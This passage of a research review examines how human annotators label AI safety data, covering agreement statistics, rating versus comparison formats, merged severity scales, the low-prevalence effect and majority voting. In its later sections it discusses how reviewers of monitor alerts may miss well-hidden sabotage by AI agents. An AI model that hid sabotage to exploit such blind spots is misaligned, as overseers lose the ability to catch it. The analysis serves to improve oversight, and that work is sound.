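| Zhao and colleagues | 1,040 prompts and replies | 10 per item | Binary, for one stated rule | Not given | 81.6% match with the dataset's labels |
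| Berlin and Swanda | 392 conversations | 3 | Binary, for each category | Not given | Unanimous on 70% to 98%, depending on category |
| Tang and colleagues | 158 phone-agent actions | 2 experts | Safe, unsafe or not useful | Not given | 86.1% agreement, kappa 0.78 |
| *AURA-Eval* | 84 agent actions | 3 | Safety label | Not given | 88.9% agreement, alpha 0.76 |
| *AgentBoundary* | 128 groups of agent episodes | At least 2 | Flags and ratings | Not given | 98.6% agreement on tool misuse |
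| Kakkar and colleagues | 691 sentences of reasoning | 2 groups of 4 | 16 labels | All traces at least partly harmful | Kappa 0.74 and 0.80 |

The rows can't be used to rank annotators, because the items, questions and statistics all differ. The study by Zhao and colleagues shows the effect of item selection more clearly, because it used the same question and the same kind of annotator for items of varying difficulty. Individual annotators matched the dataset's label 88.1% of the time on simple prompts, 82.8% on prompts that resembled ordinary professional requests, and 72.6% on replies written to be close to the line between safe and unsafe.

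Taking the majority answer of the ten annotators raised the match on those replies to 82.7%. If each annotator had a 72.6% chance of matching the label on each reply, independently of the other annotators, the majority would have matched about 89% of the time. The majority matched less often than that because the annotators tended to disagree with the label on the same replies. Those replies may have misled people, or the labels may be wrong. The labels came from five AI models, and the researchers discarded any item on which fewer than four agreed. The annotators would probably have matched the labels less often if the researchers had kept those items.

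Datasets differ in how they handle unclear cases. The experts who labeled agent records for *AgentAuditor* (2025) kept them and marked them "ambiguous". Ferrao and colleagues removed 11.4% of their annotations, mostly because a student had flagged the prompt as nonsensical, repeated or too unclear to judge. Such removals raise agreement without making the annotators better judges. Tang and colleagues found that agreement was barely lower on borderline actions (85.0%), but they tested only 40, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

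Agreement also depends on the question annotators are asked. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), three annotators answered several questions about AI replies. Kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.74 to 0.82 on whether the model had refused, 0.49 to 0.61 on a question that required separating real help from cautious, partial help, and 0.16 to 0.50 on a five-point scale. Part of the drop on the five-point scale may come from the statistic, because ordinary kappa treats a one-point difference as complete disagreement.

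### Longer definitions as a remedy

Many researchers regard disagreement as a sign of poor instructions. Berlin and Swanda of Cisco point out that most safety categories are defined in only a sentence or two, so annotators fill the gaps with their own views. They wrote a document for each category, with required elements, rulings on difficult cases and worked examples. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long.

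Four people used these documents to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Three AI models, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, did the same. The researchers then counted how often three of the people, or the three models, failed to agree unanimously on whether a conversation contained an attempt to cause or obtain harm:

| Category | Three people, per 1,000 conversations | Three models, per 1,000 conversations |
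|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The models were more often unanimous in every category, but the gap is large only for non-violent crime, which ranges from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing and hacking. HarmBench has no hate speech category, so most conversations were probably easy to label as not hate speech.

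Berlin and Swanda examined 91 cases in which most people and most models gave opposite answers. People often put a conversation in a related category, such as financial harm, without also marking it as non-violent crime. They also flagged alarming language that the documents exclude, such as death threats with no identifiable target. The researchers argue that nobody can keep such a long document in mind, so people fall back on intuition.

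The experiment shows that these models applied a long document more uniformly than these people did. It doesn't show that the models were more accurate, since three models can misread a document in the same way, and Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that models of the same generation may have similar biases. Berlin and Swanda also didn't test people with short definitions, so we don't know whether the long ones helped people. Among the models, replacing a one-paragraph definition with the full document reduced disagreement on real ChatGPT conversations by a factor of up to 57.

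The three strongest models still disagreed 191 times. The researchers checked a sample of these cases and found most of them ambiguous. The models had relied on different passages of the same document, and a person could resolve the disagreement only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

### Disagreement as information

Any definition that settles such a case takes a side, and some researchers want to preserve the disagreement instead. In 2022, Paul Röttger and colleagues distinguished prescriptive annotation, in which everyone applies one standard, from descriptive annotation, in which people give their own views. For DICES, a 2023 dataset, 123 people rated the safety of the chatbot's replies in each of 350 conversations, an unusually large number of raters per conversation. The dataset also includes the raters' age, gender, education and ethnicity, as well as labels from safety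 experts.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted simple rules to each rater's labels and compared them with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters flagged conversations in which the user said something harmful even if the reply was safe, apparently because they had misunderstood the task. This mistake can change many labels, because labels on prompts matched labels on replies for only 50.5% of pairs in the corpus of Mishra and colleagues.

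Other raters flagged replies that changed the subject instead of refusing, or that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered these replies safe, but the instructions didn't clearly say so. Ratings also differed between demographic groups. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot responded kindly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials judged this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

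Better training would help the raters who misunderstood the task, and clearer instructions would help with the follow-up questions. The flat-Earth case requires deciding whose view should count. A majority vote hides these differences. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered some conversations unsafe that the majority had labeled safe, and that a classifier trained on majority labels would not learn those groups' concerns.

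The researchers' explanations are approximate. In tests on AI annotators, the rules predicted 71% to 83% of labels correctly. The researchers don't claim that belonging to a group causes anyone's judgments. They also note that unclear instructions and conflicting values are hard to separate, because clarifying an instruction often means choosing between values.

Differences in values explain some disagreements better than others. People can reasonably differ about how a chatbot should treat someone who believes the Earth is flat. But the maintainer in the July 2026 test was a real person, regardless of what annotators believed. When annotators disagree about a fact like this, some of them are wrong, possibly the majority.

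### Few of the items concern catastrophe

The students who relabeled WildGuardMix prompts rated a request for an insult about someone's hairy back "completely harmful". Many of the smartphone cases involve payments, permissions or private information. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a dataset with 10,647 unsafe examples, each in a single category. Only 16.5% cover physical harm, weapons and drugs, compared with 21.2% for hate speech, discrimination and harassment. That first category combines weapons with drugs, so its share doesn't show how many examples involve weapons that could kill thousands.

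Annotators may agree more often than average on such cases, because some requests are blatant, or less often, because others take a weapons expert to judge. Overall agreement figures can't show which is true. If one item in 1,000 concerned a mass-casualty weapon, disagreeing on every one of those items would lower two annotators' overall agreement by at most 0.1 percentage points.

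## Experiments that judge the same outputs in different formats

The agreement studies differed in too many ways to show whether one format works better than another. A fairer test keeps the outputs fixed and changes only the question. In several such experiments, mostly on ordinary chatbot replies, people's answers often changed with the question.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same replies

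Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran an early experiment with responses from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot model. Annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7 for overall quality, including accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. In a separate task, annotators saw two responses to the same instruction and chose the better one or "equal". The researchers then turned the ratings into choices by counting the higher-rated response in each pair as the preferred one and equal ratings as a tie.

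For people, the two formats gave different results on 59.4% of 500 pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58%, but its tables show that this was the figure for an AI annotator, GPT-3.5-Turbo.)

| | Chose response 1 | Chose response 2 | Chose "equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated response 1 higher | 13.1% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| Rated response 2 higher | 6.4% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Rated both the same | 12.4% | 15.1% | 13.3% |

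Most of these mismatches involve a tie. In 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the two formats produced opposite winners in 14.2%. Ties were common in the ratings because about 80% of responses scored above 4, which left only three scores to separate them. Someone who rates two responses 6 and then slightly prefers one hasn't contradicted themselves, but the calculation counts this as an inconsistency.

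The ratings were also too imprecise to show which of two responses was better when they were close. One person's rating differed by an average of 1.08 points from the rounded average of three other people's ratings, and a one-point difference was enough to make a response the winner.

The comparisons were no more stable. One person's choice matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting cases where only one side said "equal" as half a match. Under the same scoring rule, ratings and comparisons matched 63.1% of the time (40.6% plus half of 45.0%), so the two formats disagreed about as much as people using a single format did. Both figures are only about 8 points above the roughly 55% that unrelated answers with as many ties would score.

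Bansal and colleagues asked some annotators for their reasons. In one case, the people comparing two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. The people rating the responses separately marked the denser one down for not following the instructions. The two groups seem to have been different people, so the example doesn't separate the effect of the format from ordinary differences in taste.

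In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) avoided this problem by having the same people use both formats. They took 720 conversations, each with two possible responses, from a public Anthropic dataset. Half came from data on helpfulness and half from data on harmlessness. The 33 annotators, students in a graduate computer science course, rated single responses from 1 to 5. At a different time, they chose the better response in each pair and said whether it was a little or much better.

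Neither format produced clearly higher agreement. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the graded comparisons. When the researchers reduced both to a winner or a tie, it was 0.38 for the ratings and 0.40 for the comparisons. Developers often prefer comparisons because they expect people to agree on them more easily, but this experiment doesn't support that expectation.

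The same annotator's ratings and choices agreed for 60% of pairs and gave opposite winners for about 12%. No annotator did the same task twice, so we don't know how many answers would have changed even in the same format. The format did seem to affect which items were difficult. The items on which annotators disagreed strongly in one format were mostly different from those in the other, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. So if a developer removes the most disputed items from a set of ratings, people may still disagree when they compare the rest.

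The researchers also had AI models of up to 8 billion parameters label the same data. The models agreed with one another more than people did, with a kappa of at least 0.75, although several of the pairs were two versions of the same model. Their labels matched people's only moderately, and the items the models disagreed on were almost never the ones people disagreed on. Today's best models are far more capable and may match people better.

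Even the harmlessness half of this experiment is weak evidence about judgments of danger. Annotators judged "quality", which the instructions deliberately left undefined, and a conversation about harm may not include a harmful response. In one item, a user insists on stealing a car. One response suggests Uber or Lyft, and the other says the law exists for a reason. Both are safe, so the annotator is choosing between two styles of refusal.

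Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found a much closer match between formats. Annotators rated two responses on five-point scales, then chose the better one and marked how much better it was, from "slightly better" to "much better". The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. However, the annotators did both in one task, so they had probably just decided on their ratings when they chose. The researchers also kept only the three most similar preferences for each pair, which removed outliers.

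When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still preferred one overall in 45.5% of cases. This suggests that many responses with tied ratings differ slightly, but some of these preferences may have been very weak because the form had no option for a tie. Annotators could answer "neither response is valid" if both responses were too bad to compare, and the researchers excluded those answers. In a safety dataset, excluding them could discard the pairs in which both outputs are dangerous.

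Some evidence suggests that asking for a preference directly gives more consistent answers than deriving it from ratings. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) derived preferences from the original HelpSteer2 ratings and reported a weighted kappa of 0.389, while Wang and colleagues reported 0.489 for direct preferences before removing outliers. The two calculations used different scales, which may explain part of the gap.

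### How the format affects trained models

Bansal and colleagues next trained two reward models on GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments, one on ratings and one on comparisons. Alpaca wrote 64 responses to each new instruction, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. People then judged the selected responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

When people compared responses, a randomly chosen Alpaca response won 33.9% of the time. Choosing responses with the ratings-trained reward model raised this to 39.2%, and choosing them with the comparison-trained one raised it to 45.1%. When people rated responses instead, the comparison-trained model's lead of about six points disappeared. Its gain was 4.3 points, compared with 5 for the ratings-trained model. That 0.7-point difference is too small to mean much, since the test had only 553 instructions.

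This probably happens because a reward model learns the biases of the format used to collect its training data. If people favor dense responses when they see two side by side, a reward model trained on comparisons will give dense responses high scores, and people who compare the resulting outputs will favor them for the same reason. Developers who train on comparisons should therefore also test the model in another format.

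The choice between ratings and comparisons may matter less when the data are good. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on both formats, using the same prompts and responses, and tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must score the better of two responses higher. The best model trained on ratings alone scored 93.0, the best trained on comparisons alone scored 92.7, and one that combined the two scored 94.1.

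The strength of a preference was useful for training. RewardBench's safety tasks test whether a reward model scores a refusal above a response that complies with an unsafe request. A reward model trained only on which response won scored 90.5 on these tasks. Two that also used the strength of each preference scored 93.2 and 94.6, and the ratings model also scored 94.6. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) similarly reports that people preferred models trained on feedback that records how much better a response is. Yet *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that developers often collect graded preferences but train only on which response was preferred.

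Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how much is lost through such reductions. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender on five-point scales. The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in several ways and used each version to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1.

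| Version of the toxicity ratings | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, all ratings | −0.242 |
| Three-point scale, all ratings | −0.225 |
| Binary, neutral ratings dropped | −0.198 |
| Five-point scale, average for each response | −0.229 |
| Five-point scale, majority vote | −0.158 |
| Five-point scale, one rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Five-point scale, unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

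The five-point scale reduced toxicity by about 22% more than the binary version, and keeping every rating reduced it by about 53% more than taking a majority vote.

However, Ali and colleagues made the binary version from the five-point answers without asking anyone a yes-or-no question, and they acknowledge that this may not preserve the answers' meaning. The 22% is the effect of discarding part of a detailed answer after collecting it. People who face a yes-or-no question from the start have to decide what counts as a yes, and those who would have answered "neutral" have to choose yes or no.

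The 53% is also hard to interpret. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 labels to train on, while majority vote gave only 1,761, one per response. Each response had only about three ratings, and people disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so many probably had no majority. In those cases the researchers chose a label at random, which could explain why majority vote did little better than using a single person's rating. Requiring unanimity would have left only about 260 responses, so its poor result may come from a lack of data.

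Comparing majority vote with averaging is fairer, because both give one label per response. Averaging reduced toxicity by 45% more, which supports the idea that dissenting ratings contain useful information. But toxicity here meant rudeness, disrespect, threats and attacks, which most people can recognize, and the dissenters were not pointing out a danger that everyone else had missed.

### Why merging a scale raises agreement

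Researchers often merge the points of a severity scale into "safe" and "unsafe" before they measure agreement. Suppose two annotators rate eight outputs from 1 to 5:

| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Annotator B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The annotators give the same rating to four of the eight outputs, for a kappa of 0.33. With every rating of 3 or more counted as "unsafe", they agree on all eight and kappa rises to 1. This doesn't make the annotators more accurate, because their judgments haven't changed. Merging the ratings only hides disagreements on the same side of the cutoff, along with the difference between a 4 and a 5.

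The result also depends on the cutoff. If only a 5 counts as severe enough to report, the annotators agree on six outputs and kappa is again 0.33. Output 8 is the only one that both would report. So high agreement on whether outputs are harmful at all doesn't show that people agree on which ones are severe.

Real ratings can follow this pattern. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) used a five-point harm scale for responses from eight models, and most disagreements were between neighboring points. Such disagreements matter more at some points on the scale than at others. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated responses for harm, and their overall agreement was high (alpha = 0.80). For Claude Sonnet 3.5, more than half of the disagreements were between a standard refusal and a response that was "not at all harmful", so merging those two categories loses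 little information. But for Mistral's Pixtral 12B, there was notable disagreement at the severe end of the scale, which merging would also hide.

Merging helps much less when many items are close to the line, as with the borderline prompts that Ferrao and colleagues gave to students.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) shows how merging ratings can make a severity scale look better tested than it is. An AI model rated the severity of counseling dialogues from 1 to 5, while two experts judged only whether each dialogue was harmful. The researchers counted every AI rating of 2 or more as "harmful", left out dialogues on which an expert was neutral, and found high agreement. They concluded that the severity scale captured clinically meaningful distinctions, but the agreement would have been just as high if the AI model had confused mild harm with severe harm, because ratings from 2 to 5 all counted as the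 same answer.

Wang and colleagues raised their kappa from 0.49 to 0.88 without merging, by excluding outliers, pairs with widely spread answers and pairs without a clear winner. Such exclusions can be reasonable when the aim is to train on clear examples of quality, but they can discard harmful cases when the aim is to find harm. For *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harm to disabled people, two annotators labeled each of 525 prompt-response pairs and disagreed on 143. Another rater judged 57 of the disputed pairs harmful. Of the pairs on which the annotators agreed, 17.5% were labeled harmful, compared with 23.6% of all pairs. Dropping the disputed pairs would have removed 46% of the pairs finally labeled harmful.

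### Separate questions about harm and helpfulness

Splitting a question can improve agreement without discarding anything. For *Safe RLHF*, annotators compared responses on helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they made one overall choice. Inspectors checked a tenth of the work and approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but less than 80% of the overall ones. This suggests that the higher agreement wasn't just a statistical artifact, but it doesn't establish accuracy, because the inspectors were also people applying the project's guidelines.

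An overall choice forces annotators to weigh help against harm. Two people may agree that one response is more useful and the other safer, yet choose differently because they give these qualities different weight. Good and bad qualities often occur together. Of the responses that people in Ali and colleagues' study rated as emotionally aware, 20.8% also received a toxic rating. The problem is worse for dangerous requests, where a more competent response does more harm. An annotator judging overall quality may reward accurate, well-organized instructions for a weapon, even though they are more dangerous than confused ones.

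More specific questions can increase agreement further. *LMUnit* (2024) compared ordinary pairwise judgments with judgments made after annotators had answered test questions about the responses. Kappa was 0.04 for the ordinary judgments and 0.52 with the questions. This improvement is far larger than any difference between ratings and comparisons in the experiments above. However, annotators also learned from the questions what to look for, so they would agree just as well if the questions left out the most dangerous feature.

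Asking for more detail can also lower agreement. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained annotators first picked the best of five summaries, and later ranked as many of the best ones as they wished. Average kappa for the top choice fell from 0.59 to 0.46. The ranking task also came with a new interface, and kappa recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations, so part of the fall probably came from unfamiliarity.

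### What may carry over to catastrophic behavior

These experiments include almost no behavior relevant to catastrophes, but some of their patterns probably apply to it. For example, people agree more on which harms are worse than on how severe each harm is. The four annotators who rated the prompts in *DisaBench* ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4. A fixed severity threshold would therefore give very different results depending on the annotator.

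Annotators also use scales very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts rated aesthetic quality on a five-point scale, and the share of ratings at either end ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) warns that some people may also use only the ends of the scale when rating safety, and proposes testing whether a violation is more likely to be severe when a given person scores it higher. A company that relies on severity thresholds could run this test on each annotator before using their ratings.

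Individual ratings can be inconsistent even within one format. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analyzed harm ratings for three pairs of prompts, where both prompts in a pair should have received about the same rating. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than the researchers considered acceptable. This happened in 5.0% of cases for a harmless-looking pair about Goldman Sachs, whose prompts both had an average rating of 6.2. It happened in 24.2% of cases for a pair about a nuclear reactor, whose prompts had average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7. Three pairs are too few to show that people are less consistent about severe harms, but the nuclear example is a reason not to rely on small differences between severity ratings.

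Annotators are more likely to judge two outputs consistently across formats when the difference between them is large. Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons conflicted on pairs that were closer in quality than the others. In Wang and colleagues' data, 93.4% of the strongest preferences coincided with a gap of three or four points in helpfulness. An annotator who understands that one transcript contains sabotage and the other doesn't would probably say so in any format.

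If the annotator doesn't notice the sabotage, the two transcripts look about equally good, and the choice between them may depend on tone or length, as it can for ordinary replies. None of these experiments can show which format best helps annotators notice a hidden danger, because none compared the answers with ground truth. They also didn't vary how rare the harmful outputs were, and rarity may affect a yes-or-no label differently from a stated probability.

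## How human judgment changes when dangerous cases are rare

The earlier calculations of precision assumed that annotators' error rates stay the same however rare the dangerous cases are. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1960s, mostly with letters, medical images and airport baggage, and it usually fails. When targets become rare, people miss more of them, even if they recognize the same targets well when they are common. Under some conditions, people instead start to see danger in harmless cases. Feedback largely determines which of these happens, and a company that employs annotators can control it.

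### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates an annotator's sensitivity from their criterion, both of which affect the miss rate. Suppose every transcript gives the annotator a weaker or stronger impression of danger. Dangerous transcripts give stronger impressions on average, but some safe transcripts give stronger impressions than some dangerous ones. Sensitivity measures how well the annotator can tell the two groups apart, and it is the distance between the average impressions from dangerous and safe transcripts, in standard deviations. The criterion is how strong an impression the annotator needs before answering "dangerous".

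Researchers calculate both from the hit rate, which is the share of dangerous cases that the annotator catches, and the false-alarm rate:

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. An annotator who catches 84% of dangerous transcripts and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0. Another who catches 50% and wrongly flags 2.3% also has a sensitivity of 2, but a criterion of 1. The second annotator tells dangerous transcripts from safe ones just as well but needs more evidence before flagging one. Psychologists call a high criterion "conservative", which can be confusing in safety work, where a "conservative" reviewer usually means one who flags too much.

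Raising the criterion can make sense when dangerous cases are rare. If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, an annotator who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should set

c = ln[(1 − b) / b] / d′

where b is the base rate. At a base rate of 10%, an annotator with a sensitivity of 2 should use a criterion of about 1.1. Mistakes then fall from 16% of all transcripts to 7%, but the annotator misses 54% of the dangerous ones. At a base rate of 1%, the same rule leads the annotator to miss 90%.

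This rule treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is nine times as bad, the best criterion at a base rate of 10% is 0 again. A company that scores its annotators on overall accuracy therefore rewards them for missing rare dangers.

### The prevalence effect

When targets are rare, people need more evidence before they report one, so they miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes a 2005 experiment in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

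*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the largest meta-analysis of such experiments. It combines 62 effects from 29 publications on visual search, each comparing a low base rate of targets (1% to 30%) with a higher one (40% to 60%). On average, the criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). If criteria follow a bell curve, a typical person searching for rare targets is more reluctant to report one than about 96% of people searching for common targets. Sensitivity did not reliably differ (a difference of 0.13, with a confidence interval that includes zero).

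The shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they were right, although the estimate is imprecise. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, explain that feedback reveals the base rate. Someone who mostly answers "no" and keeps hearing that this is correct can infer that targets are rare. Feedback also gives people a reason to flag less, because most of the mistakes it shows them are false alarms. If the first annotator above judged 100 transcripts, ten of them dangerous, feedback would reveal about 14 false alarms and only one or two misses.

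Experience seems, at most, to reduce this shift in judgment. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. Lyu and colleagues asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to identify blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that can indicate leukemia. The experts shifted less than the novices, but they still shifted, including those who review more than 1,000 blood smears a year.

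The average of −1.80 may overstate the shift. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which can happen when researchers leave weak results unpublished, though Caruso and colleagues think differences in study design are a more likely cause. They also lacked the data they needed for more than half of the roughly 140 effects that met their criteria. The direction of the effect is much less doubtful, since even the range they predict for future studies lies entirely below zero.

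People also tend to stop searching sooner when targets are rare. This hardly matters for a picture of one cell but could matter a lot for a long transcript, because an annotator who stops reading halfway will miss any dangerous behavior in the second half.

### When people widen the definition instead

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues reported the opposite effect in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). They showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This still happened when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency.

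The last of the seven studies most resembles AI annotation because it used written text. Participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed experiments. When clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found a similar but small effect in judgments of which symptoms count as mental illness.

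The main difference from studies of the prevalence effect is that these participants did not learn whether their answers were right. Without feedback, people who keep answering "no" may suspect that they are overlooking something. But concept change is less dependable than the prevalence effect. Lyu and colleagues point out that it is robust for categories without a clear standard, such as "blue", and weaker or absent for others. In their own experiment, removing feedback eliminated the prevalence effect in novices and experts but did not reliably reverse it.

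Prior expectations can also produce the prevalence effect. Lyu and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people raised their criterion for reporting a target without any feedback, because they knew from experience or from the researchers that targets were rare. This may explain a result in *Hip fracture or not?* (2023), where experts became more reluctant to report fractures when fractures were rare, while novices became more willing. The evidence for that contrast is fairly weak (p = 0.04).

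### Which effect to expect in AI labeling

Annotators of AI behavior usually can't get feedback on their real work, because nobody knows the right answers yet. Many labeling companies instead mix in test items with known answers and tell annotators how they did on those. Annotators then come to expect the base rate in the test items, even if the real work has a different one.

Feedback can affect people's judgments even after it stops. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, collected more than 300,000 judgments of skin lesions from 803 people on DiagnosUs, an app for labeling medical images. People judged images in blocks of 80, with cancer in either 20% or 50% of them. After a block with feedback and few cancers, people were more reluctant to report cancer in the next block, even if that block gave no feedback. After a block with feedback and many cancers, they were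 more willing to report it. The effect did not fade during the next block, or when people waited a day or more before starting it. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next one.

These results suggest the following predictions for AI labeling:

| What annotators experience | Likely change as dangerous cases become rare |
|---|---|
| Feedback on test items, few of them dangerous | More misses, fewer false alarms |
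| Feedback on test items, half of them dangerous | Much smaller rise in misses, more false alarms |
| No feedback, but they know that danger is rare | More misses |
| No feedback or known base rate, vague category such as "manipulative" | Wider definition, more false alarms |
| No feedback or known base rate, clear category such as "deleted the log files" | Little change |

Annotators looking for catastrophic behavior probably know that it is rare, so the main risk is that they will miss it. Annotators labeling vaguer and milder faults without feedback are more likely to widen their definition of a fault. The same project could therefore exaggerate minor problems and overlook severe ones.

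Both effects can also distort comparisons over time. Suppose a developer trains a model until its share of unsafe outputs falls from 20% to 5%. If annotators widen their definition of "unsafe", their labels will show a smaller improvement than the real one. If they become more reluctant to flag outputs, their labels will show a larger improvement than the real one. Having annotators judge old and new outputs in one shuffled batch would avoid this.

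Annotators' judgment depends on the base rate among the cases they see, which automated screening can change. Lyu and colleagues describe how an image analyzer in many large hospitals examines blood samples first, so the technologist sees a higher share of abnormal cells than occurs across all patients. Similarly, if one in ten of a monitor's alerts is real, reviewers of those alerts work at a base rate of 10%, even if only one transcript in 100,000 is dangerous.

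### When more annotators make the result worse

A common response to unreliable labels is to collect several for each item and take the majority. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, show that this can fail when targets are rare. They first reanalyzed two experiments in which 96 students judged pictures of white blood cells. The original researchers told the students what share of the cells in each block were blasts but gave no feedback after the practice rounds. As that share fell, misses rose and false alarms fell. (The paper's introduction says that false alarms rise too, but its results show the opposite.)

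When 10% of the cells were blasts, individual students missed an average of 51.1% of the blasts. Epping and colleagues also took majority votes from groups of three, five and seven students. Larger groups missed more blasts at this 10% base rate, but fewer at base rates of 25% and 50%.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose each annotator has a probability p of recognizing a dangerous case, independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three recognize it, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The gain over one annotator is

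p³ + 3p²(1 − p) − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The first two factors are positive whenever p is between 0 and 1, so the sign depends on 2p − 1. The majority beats a single annotator if p is above one half and does worse if p is below it. The same formula gives these miss rates:

| Misses by one annotator | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 12.6% |
| 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
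| 60% | 64.8% | 71.0% |

At a miss rate of 51.1%, majority voting does little harm, and the main loss is the money spent on six additional annotators who don't improve the result. The harm becomes serious if most annotators miss most of the dangerous cases, which is plausible for well-hidden sabotage. An average miss rate below 50% can also hide such cases. If everyone easily recognizes half of the dangerous transcripts, and each annotator has only a 20% chance of recognizing each of the others, individuals miss 40% overall. A majority vote of seven would catch the easy half but miss about 97% of the hard half.

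### Stated probabilities and recalibration

Epping and colleagues next ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs with 290 people, who competed for prizes of up to $30. Blasts made up 20% of the unlabeled images that the platform wanted people to judge. A third of the images people saw were test items with feedback, and blasts made up either 20% or 50% of these test items. People either gave yes-or-no answers or moved a slider to state the probability that the cell was a blast. Combining the two blast rates with the two ways of answering gave four groups of 67 to 75 people.

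When blasts made up 50% of the feedback, people missed fewer of the blasts among the unlabeled images and raised more false alarms, so the two kinds of error were much closer to equal. This happened with both answer formats, even though every group saw the same unlabeled images.

With 20% blasts in the feedback, individuals missed 35–40% of blasts and wrongly flagged 10–15% of other cells, whether they gave yes-or-no labels or probabilities (a probability above 50% counted as a "yes"). But when the researchers combined nine people's answers, the average of their probabilities missed far fewer blasts than the majority of their labels. Estimates of 45% and 2% both become "no" as labels, so a majority vote loses the difference between them.

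Probabilities also allow correction afterwards. Epping and colleagues used the test items to fit a formula that converts a stated probability p into a corrected one, f(p):

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

The number β moves all probabilities up or down, and α spreads them out or pulls them together. For example, with α = 1 and β = 1.7, a stated 36% becomes about 75%. The researchers first fitted the formula to each person separately. They then averaged nine people's corrected answers and fitted the formula again to those averages.

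| Labels, with 20% blasts in the feedback | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, either format | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected | About 60% | About 3% |
| Nine people, yes-or-no majority | 28% | Below about 3% |
| Nine people, corrected individually | About 55% | Below about 3% |
| Nine people, corrected individually and then as a crowd | About 9% | About 3% |

Correcting each person's estimates separately led to many more misses. Epping and colleagues suggest that each person saw too few test items for a stable correction. Another likely reason is that a well-calibrated probability for a rare event is often below 50%, even when the evidence points toward danger. Suppose blasts make up 20% of cells, and three well-calibrated people each give a cell a 40% chance of being a blast because they saw evidence that doubled the probability. If they each noticed different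 evidence, combining it would raise the chance to about 83%. But the average of their estimates is still 40%, so a 50% cutoff would classify the cell as healthy.

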